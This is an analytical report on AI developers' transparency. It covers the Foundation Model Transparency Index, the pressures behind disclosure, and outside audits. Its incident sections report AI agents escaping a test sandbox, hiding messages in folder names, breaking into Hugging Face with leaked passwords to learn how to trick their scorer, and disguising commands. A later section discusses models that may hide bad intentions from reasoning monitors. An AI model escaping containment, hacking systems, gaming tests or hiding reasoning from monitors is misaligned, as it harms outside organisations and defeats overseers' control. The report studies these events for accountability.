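- **Are developers disclosing more than before?** If they were opening up steadily without being forced to, new rules would be harder to justify. If they are publishing less as competition grows, voluntary openness is a poor thing to rely on.
- **Which pressures produce disclosure?** Sacks's position is more attractive if lawsuits and customers do most of the work. If laws do, a victory for xAI would cost the public a great deal.
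- **How much can auditors find out?** Confidential disclosure is a good answer to the worry about trade secrets only if the people who receive it can tell when a developer is wrong or lying.
- **Do consequences follow?** The critics who want binding limits are right about disclosure if a developer can publish bad news, or break a promise, and carry on as before.

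## Are developers disclosing more than before?

As of late 2025, developers were probably not disclosing more than before, at least in public. The main evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Changes in method exaggerate both the rise and the fall. Even so, several large developers did stop publishing some information they used to publish, and the best-known closed developers still disclose very little about the internals of their models.

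### How the index works

The 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, compute and code. Thirty cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. Each indicator is worth one point, so publishing a list of changes between versions counts as much as disclosing the amount of compute used in training. In 2025, every company earned the point for listing changes, and two earned the point for disclosing training compute.

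Developers earn points for disclosing their practices, even if those practices are poor. One indicator covers the developer's policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith, and a developer can earn the point by stating that it offers them no protection. The scores also depend on companies' own statements, so a false answer could earn a point as easily as a true one.

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model. Seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports on six others from public sources, with an AI agent helping them search, and left the rest out. Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to send its first response to its scores, which often led to long email exchanges and sometimes to new disclosures.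 This stage raised scores by almost 10 points on average, and by 19 points for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
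| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 40.69 | |

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, earning 15% of the available points. They did not do much better on usage data (25%), compute (26%) and the model's impact (29%). They scored highest on safeguards for people building on the model (75%), followed by release information and acceptable-use policies (69% each). These are mostly documents that customers need or a company's lawyers would want anyway.

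Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most. Published figures tend to be for much smaller models. In 2024, AI21 and Writer each reported training runs that used less than 1% of the 10^26 operations at which California's law starts to apply. Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition published nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training.

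### How much of the rise and fall is real

The 2024 rise is easier to interpret because the indicators stayed the same. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) instead asked companies to write their own reports, in which companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise.

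The disclosure was real, since anyone can read the reports, but companies made it in response to a questionnaire. AI21's score rose from 25 points to 75 for the same model. OpenAI, also scored on the same model as before, gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its detector for AI-generated content because the detector was inaccurate.

The drop in scores in 2025 has at least three causes besides companies becoming more secretive. The researchers changed which companies they scored, changed the indicators, and wrote almost half of the reports themselves.

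The average score fell 17 points mostly because the set of companies changed. Five developers that averaged about 63 in the 2024 edition were not in the 2025 edition, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, which accounts for only about 6 of the 17 points.

Scores also vary with who wrote the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from the method, because an outsider can hardly find out how a company organises its staff or divides its compute unless the company discloses it. But companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable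 weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that did so in both years, the average fell only slightly, from 56 to 54.

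Five of those seven companies scored lower, with Meta losing 29 points and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. The average looks stable because the gains at IBM and Writer, which few consumers use, made up for most of the losses at companies whose products reach hundreds of millions of people. Transparency improved for someone choosing a supplier of business software but got worse for someone worried about the most widely used chatbots.

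Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. Another 36 are revised, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Many became stricter. A developer could once earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically targeted in the final stages of training. To get credit for a test that others can repeat, it has to release the code and prompts.

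Some indicators became easier, though. Developers now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. A company that trains on rented computers can earn the point for energy use by saying it lacks the figure and explaining why. The researchers meant to make scoring stricter overall, but the total scores can't show whether the stricter changes outweighed the lenient ones.

Mistral's 37-point fall, the largest, shows how hard these causes are to separate. Mistral didn't write a report, it was scored on new indicators, and its new flagship model was closed, whereas the previous one had open weights. It lost all 15 of its upstream points. Some of the decline must reflect a real loss of openness, since Mistral stopped releasing its main model's weights. Anthropic's 5-point fall is small enough that the new indicators and the missing report could explain all of it.

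Companies also became less willing to take part, and no change in scoring can explain that. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 74% of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft took part in 2024 and declined in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell mainly to businesses.

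### What companies stopped publishing

A more direct way to look for a decline is to check whether a company has stopped answering a question it used to answer. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

In 2024 AI21 disclosed that it had trained its flagship model on 1.2 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10^23 operations, and it estimated the energy used and carbon emitted. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 flagship, and cited its cloud providers' sustainability programmes in place of the energy and carbon estimates. It still scored 66 on the index, the third-highest total, so a company can score well even after it stops disclosing some of its most useful figures.

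OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of the computers that trained GPT-4, but did not name one for o3, its 2025 flagship. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI also explained how reviewers and automated filters caught people misusing its models, and how it warned, suspended or banned those users. The o3 system card has much less detail on this.

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. It listed the kinds of harmful request it trained Llama 2 to handle, such as help with terrorism or self-harm, but did not do so for Llama 4. It also stopped giving the number of chips it trained on. This omission is trivial because Meta published the type of chip and the total hours of chip time, which are arguably a better guide to the scale of training.

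Late disclosure can matter as well as missing disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its model card and technical report, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). In the meantime, people were using the model without the information Google had promised.

These examples are better evidence of a decline than the average score, because they don't depend on how anyone weights the indicators. But they are only examples, and most involve a new model replacing an old one. A company might reasonably consider its new training method more valuable than the last and disclose less about it.

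Companies have become more explicit about refusing to disclose information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry says that the company withholds proprietary information to protect its competitive position. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons. For example, it endorses an industry method for measuring training compute but will not publish the result, because competitors could combine that number with the model's size and architecture to work out its approach. xAI made a similar argument about training data in its lawsuit.

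Some disclosure has increased. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their weights had published nothing about doing so, according to an earlier study. Wan and colleagues say their questions prompted some of the new disclosures. Anthropic has published analyses of how people use Claude, including one based on a million conversations. IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's.

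### Documents and internals

The index mixes documents about a model with access to the model itself, so a company can raise its total a long way without opening anything up. A few indicators do concern internals:

| Item | What earns the point | Companies that earned it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them free | AI21, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
| Architecture | Enough detail for others to build the same design | The same five |
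| Access to training data | A named, financially independent outsider can examine the data directly | IBM |
| Recipe for training data | A list of all the data others could obtain, and where to get it | IBM |
| Training code | Others can use it to train and run the model | IBM |

None of the 100 indicators covers the activity inside the network as it runs.

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the items in the table, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some of them disclose little even in documents. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI one of the 34 upstream points for o3, because the company explained how websites can block its data-collecting crawler. OpenAI's description of the training data mentioned public information, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. The researchers judged this too vague to earn even the point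 for naming its methods of acquiring data.

System prompts and reasoning traces reveal more about how a product works than most documents do, though they are not strictly internals. AI21, Anthropic and IBM earned the point for publishing the full text of a system prompt, but OpenAI did not.

The indicator for reasoning traces, the text a model writes before answering, is lenient. OpenAI earned the point by showing users summaries and explaining why it hides the full traces. A developer can also earn it by showing no traces and giving a reason. The scores therefore don't show how many companies let the public read the full traces.

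There is no clear trend in access to internals. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, AI21 and IBM moved from a closed flagship model to an open-weight one, Mistral did the reverse, and the other six did not change. Almost all companies kept their training data closed in both years. Neither AI21 nor IBM makes the most capable models, so their shift is weak evidence about access to those models.

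Open weights are also a weaker sign of a company's general transparency than they seem. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points in 2025, and the eight closed ones averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30, less than the closed average. Those three also make the most important open models of the five. They disclose little about which risks they tested for or how people use their models, and DeepSeek earned no points for monitoring its model after release.

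Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 and IBM released what others would need to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much a good score reflects memorized answers. Only four companies (AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of risk tests when they released their models. Companies have much less reason to publish a high score in helping hackers than a high score in mathematics.

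### What has moved out of public view

The index counts only public information, so a developer's score would fall if it told the public slightly less than before, even if it told regulators ten times as much.

Partnership on AI thinks disclosure is moving "behind closed doors". For its 2026 report, it used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and other documents to assess how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. It rated progress on four practices separately for the leading companies and the rest of the field.

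The leaders made "significant" progress on sharing information about how people use their models. They made only "moderate" progress on the other three practices: supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field made "limited" progress on reporting incidents and violations and "moderate" progress on research and feedback. The summary rates the rest of the field's progress on usage information as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another, so that rating is unreliable.

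According to the report, the public has more information about AI use and its possible effects on jobs than ever before, but still doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the extent of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. They publish warnings about entry-level jobs but no research on the risk of abuse among the workers who help build their models. They voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users.

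This can be true even though companies earned only 25% of the index's points for usage data in 2025, because an average can stay low while a few companies improve a lot. Writer earned all of the points, IBM 80% and Anthropic 60%, while six companies earned none. The two projects also measure different things, since Partnership on AI rates progress and the index measures how much a company discloses at a given time.

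The claim about private disclosure to governments is plausible, but a review of public documents can't establish how much companies share. The rules themselves are better evidence, since much of the information that California and the EU's code require goes only to officials. Developers that follow these rules are very likely telling governments more than they did in 2024. The same rules could either increase or reduce what developers tell the public. They require some new public documents, but they also give companies a respectable reason to refuse requests for more, which is that the regulator already has the information.

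### What would settle the question

The 2025 index is too early to show the effects of the new laws. It scored models released by about May 2025, and the researchers finished collecting companies' responses that September, before California's law took effect or the European Commission could fine anyone under the EU's rules. The flagship models it scored, such as o3 and Claude 4, are now several generations old.

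Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise in later editions, because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and the indicators are aligned with the EU's template. Such a rise would show that developers follow a legal requirement, not that they have become more open by choice, so a later edition should report legally required and voluntary items separately.

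A convincing measure of the trend would track the same companies over time and keep a core of indicators unchanged. It would score what an outsider can find before contacting a company separately from what the company adds when asked. The first score would show what the public can ordinarily learn, and it would not fall just because a company was too busy to fill in a form. Model internals would also need their own score, so that a longer usage policy could not offset the loss of open weights.

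A partial comparison is already possible because the companies' 2024 and 2025 reports are public. Someone could take the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies in both editions, and count how many of the 81 answers became more or less informative. Nine indicators are a narrow base, but changes in scoring and membership would not affect the count.

For frontier developers, the most useful comparison would be between the last system cards they published voluntarily and the first they published under SB 53. It would cover whether the new cards contain test results, thresholds or outside assessments that the old ones lacked, whether they came out on time, and how much the company redacted. If a company's reports became longer after January 2026 but contained no more of these results, thresholds or assessments, the law would have done little to increase disclosure. Counting documents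 would reveal little, because the law requires them and most of these companies already published something similar.

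## Which pressures have produced commitments?

Developers have disclosed the most in response to accidents and promised the most in response to the prospect of legislation. Rankings and embarrassment have mostly led them to produce documents that were easy to publish. It is harder to show that employees or investors changed what any company disclosed. Several of these pressures arrived within weeks of one another in the summer of 2026, so it is often unclear which one led a particular company to act.

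### Asking and ranking

The mildest form of pressure is to ask developers for information and publish a score. In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked developers for reports on their models, and the developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. It is fairly clear that the request led to these disclosures, because they appeared in the requested reports.

It is less clear why the companies answered. Some may have wanted a better rank than their competitors. Others may never have thought of publishing those facts until somebody asked. A company that doesn't mind a low score can still ignore the question, and in 2025 most of the companies the researchers contacted declined to write a report.

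### Public embarrassment

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. One user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the supposed genocide, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt.

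xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to let the public comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. In its statement, quoted by IT-Online, it presented these steps as a way to improve Grok's "transparency and reliability".

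Embarrassment is the most likely reason xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, since the promise came within days and addressed the exact fault. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, but it began publishing the prompts only after the second episode.

The promise also required little disclosure, since a system prompt is a short text that reveals nothing about the weights or the training data. Readers cannot confirm that Grok is using the version on GitHub, which matters because the original problem was that somebody had changed the prompt without following the rules.

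Google's case shows that embarrassment can be slow to produce disclosure. A timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, records that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety testing. On 3 April a Google product head said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Six days later Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A minimal model card appeared about a month after the release, and a longer report seems to have followed in late June.

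In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter, published by PauseAI (2025), called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The letter could not have prompted the longer report, which had come out two months earlier. The press coverage in April may have led Google to publish a model card sooner, but Google may also have planned to publish one once it was finished.

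Other companies resisted the same kind of criticism that year. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Companies choose labels like this and "experimental" themselves, so they can skip a report without admitting that they have broken a promise. The British lawmakers asked Google to define "deployment" clearly for this reason. California's SB 53 leaves large developers less room to do this, because it defines a frontier model by training compute and requires the report by the release date.

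### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

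The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They found they could leave one another messages there by encoding them in folder names. They also exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face passwords that someone had left exposed online and shared them with the others. Over the next two days agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

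Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected the activity to the attack on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

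OpenAI spoke publicly soon after it knew, but it had little choice. The victim had already gone public and was investigating, so others might well have traced the attack to OpenAI. Events that stayed inside the company came out much more slowly. In late May, one of its teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the public didn't learn about this until August.

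OpenAI says the managers who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how important the message board was, so the delay may have come from poor internal communication rather than secrecy. The delay still suggests that an accident is much more likely to become public when it harms someone outside the company.

### What METR was allowed to investigate

On 29 July OpenAI updated its first statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026) to announce that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, would examine the agents' behaviour. METR was already pressing for such investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

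Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with the full reasoning traces, which the company usually hides. METR took no payment, and the report says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

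The agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026). This is an important correction to OpenAI's first public account, which said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. Within four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and feared that the scorer would fail them for cheating.

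About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some volunteered to end their own runs early so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised the command it was running as a different one. OpenAI's investigation found that its version of the scorer did not contain the check the agents were guarding against, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

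OpenAI still controlled what the investigators could look into. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. It excluded:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
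- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problems

These exclusions matter because OpenAI made strong claims about some of these subjects. For example, it says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR and Redwood had no mandate to test that claim, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

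OpenAI's 37-page technical report came out on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. Forlini notes that it included neither the prompt OpenAI had given the agents nor any of the code involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had published updates along the way because it thought the wider community should learn from the incident. That may well be true, but customers and lawmakers were also asking what had happened.

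By 6 August, Anthropic and then Meta had followed OpenAI in reporting incidents, and by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the others to search their own records. It may also have made reporting less damaging, because a company that reports the third incident of a kind attracts less attention than the company that reports the first. The state laws probably did not compel any of these announcements, since they define reportable incidents narrowly and the reports go to officials in confidence.

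This openness may not last. A detailed account of a company's mistakes is useful to anyone who wants to sue the company, so lawyers may advise the next company to publish less.

### Staff

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

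The open letter from frontier lab employees contains no requests to the companies and does not mention disclosure. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, separately called for more transparency about frontier training and internal use, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, but did not say what it would do or by when.

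Describing the letter as pressure from staff on their managers is also misleading, because Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Nor can the letter have caused Anthropic's call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, which Anthropic made on 4 June, before the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

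According to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers and quoted by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Support was highest where the chief executive agreed. Anthropic's staff may have persuaded their leaders earlier, or people may find it easier to sign a letter when their boss has signed it too.

Private warnings seem to have achieved less. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. If employees gave the newspaper this information, the whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws do not protect them for doing so.

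Employees' clearest power is their knowledge of things the public doesn't know. A letter supporting a general policy makes little use of that knowledge. Asking each company to publish its record of internal incidents would have better tested whether staff can obtain disclosure.

### Lawmakers and OpenAI's change of position

Altman told reporters on 29 July that he supported federal AI legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning. Its proposals included common protocols for testing and independent assessment, incident-reporting rules, and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. It also wanted companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules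 before it adjourns*, 2026).

Six days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported such a federal mandate. That same week, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate.

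The break-in probably influenced what OpenAI asked for. It wanted monitoring for misaligned behaviour and notice of circumvented controls, both of which would have helped in July. But state law had also changed OpenAI's incentives. Illinois will require it to hire an auditor from 2028 whatever Congress does, so a federal audit might not cost it much more and would bind competitors nationwide. The FRONTIER Act would also displace some state duties, which would suit a company facing several sets of rules.

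OpenAI backed four California bills at the same time, and Governor Newsom signed two of them on 8 September. OpenAI's support for the bills counts against the idea that it only wants to escape state regulation. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a national baseline that Congress can later adopt. A company with a large lobbying staff could use that approach to shape the federal standard. Stanciuc similarly says that companies usually ask for the kind of regulation that suits them.

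OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but later pushed to toughen it. This suggests that once a law binds a developer, the developer has a reason to want its competitors bound too. Lawmakers may therefore get more support for a second law than for the first, even if nobody at the company has changed their mind about safety.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. According to Mascellino, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

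| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitors the model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps it from hacking other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from all of the above and makes sure the company fixes any problems |

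The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Its one-page text leaves little room for an auditing standard or rules on who may audit. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the accord does not appear to require the companies to publish them, so a company could keep this promise without telling the public anything new.

The White House obtained a similar promise in July 2023 from seven companies, which agreed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". The commitments did not specify who would audit the technology, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. Google was bound by that promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The 2026 accord adds the board committee and the internal check, which are improvements on paper, but it still relies on each company to choose its own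 auditor.

The companies signed voluntarily because the accord was also an alternative to legislation. Congress was discussing mandatory audits that month, and Trump opposed new rules. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and according to Basu, the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. The accord could therefore delay legislation or provide Congress with a first draft of it.

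The government has been less open about its own plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, on the grounds that Congress would need it to write good laws. Part of the framework was public by mid-September, but only because another group had used the public-records law to obtain it.

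### Buyers, investors and public opinion

The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model needs to know the model's limits, and the bank's lawyers may refuse to approve a supplier that won't answer their questions. Customers can also switch suppliers, which gives them leverage over AI companies that people who only read about them in the news don't have.

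There are at least two other explanations. These companies do not make the most capable models, so they have fewer secrets that a leading competitor would want. They may also use openness to stand out because they cannot win on ability. Demand from buyers doesn't always lead to public disclosure, because a large customer can get answers privately under a confidentiality agreement.

Investors have stronger legal rights than customers. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its finances and main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus, which leaked in September, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from such lawsuits, and Anthropic's leaders had already said similar things in public. A general warning also doesn't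 describe how a particular model behaved in a test.

Filings are more likely to reveal how much a developer spends, including on computing, one of the subjects developers disclose least about. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". A delay would also postpone OpenAI's required disclosures.

Public opinion is harder to trace because it usually reaches companies through other people, such as the reporters who asked xAI about Grok and the British lawmakers who wrote to Google. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed at the signing of the accord the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. But he was speaking beside a president who could help or hurt his company.

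Public opinion does not seem to push developers directly toward disclosure. In the 2025 index, OpenAI and Meta scored far below IBM and Writer, even though their consumer products are more popular and they have more users to lose. Most people probably choose a chatbot because it works well or costs little, even if they tell pollsters they want safety audits. Opinion is likely to matter more when voters' worries give a lawmaker a reason to write a bill.

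### Telling the explanations apart

The events of 2026 came so close together that timing alone cannot settle what caused what:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that Claude Mythos can find and exploit hidden software flaws |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated pause mechanism |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
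| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 29 July | Altman backs federal legislation; OpenAI announces the METR investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports |
| 9 September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules |
| 15 September | OpenAI backs federal audits |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord |

Altman's statement on 29 July came eight days after OpenAI admitted to the break-in and one day after the staff letter. The break-in seems the more likely cause, since it gave lawmakers a specific reason to question him. He was also in Washington to meet them, so he may have prepared the statement before the letter appeared.

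A company that makes a commitment may want to head off a stricter rule, replace several state laws with one, or look trustworthy to customers. Each motive would lead to different behaviour. A company trying to head off stricter rules would make promises when a bill is close to passing and weaken them once the bill fails. One that mainly wants to replace state laws would lose interest in a federal audit bill if Congress removed the part that displaces them. A company that wants good publicity would choose a commitment that is easy to announce and easy to keep, as xAI's was.

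If Congress proposed federal audits that left all state duties in place and OpenAI still supported them, a wish to pre-empt state law would be a poor explanation for its support. The accord can be tested by whether each signatory names its outside auditor, publishes the terms of the audit and says when the first one will finish. A company that had done none of this a year later would look as though it had signed mainly to avoid a law.

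If companies kept the logs METR has asked for, and an outsider could read them, the outsider could compare how many accidents became public when someone outside the company was harmed and how many did when no one outside was. A large gap would mean that companies disclose accidents mainly when someone else is likely to do it first.

The effect of rankings can be tested by experiment. For each company, the index's researchers could choose half of the unanswered indicators at random and ask only about those. If companies then published much more on the half they were asked about, the request would be the cause. To find out whether the ranking adds anything, they could promise to publish scores for some companies and send the others requests without that promise. A few dozen companies would be a small sample, but the results would be better evidence than anyone has now about why developers answer.

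## How much can auditors find out?

Outside evaluators have found mistakes in a developer's safety claims that the public could not have found. But they depend on the developer for almost all of their evidence, and nobody knows how many problems they miss. The fullest record is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR saw more and more of what happens inside the company, but by the end Anthropic was redacting most of METR's best evidence.

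### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, and contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. It might deliberately do safety research badly or poison the training data of its successor. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

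METR's main job was to check Anthropic's argument. From 20 August it could read the full report, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact. It could also read an internal team's criticism of the report and sample data from earlier tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning trace.

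The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses points for writing about bad intentions may learn to leave them out. No outsider could have discovered the mistake by querying the model.

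METR also tried to check whether Anthropic was telling the truth. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the official one. By the time it published, it had interviewed one volunteer and found no substantial inconsistency, but a single interview is a very weak test of a company's honesty. METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

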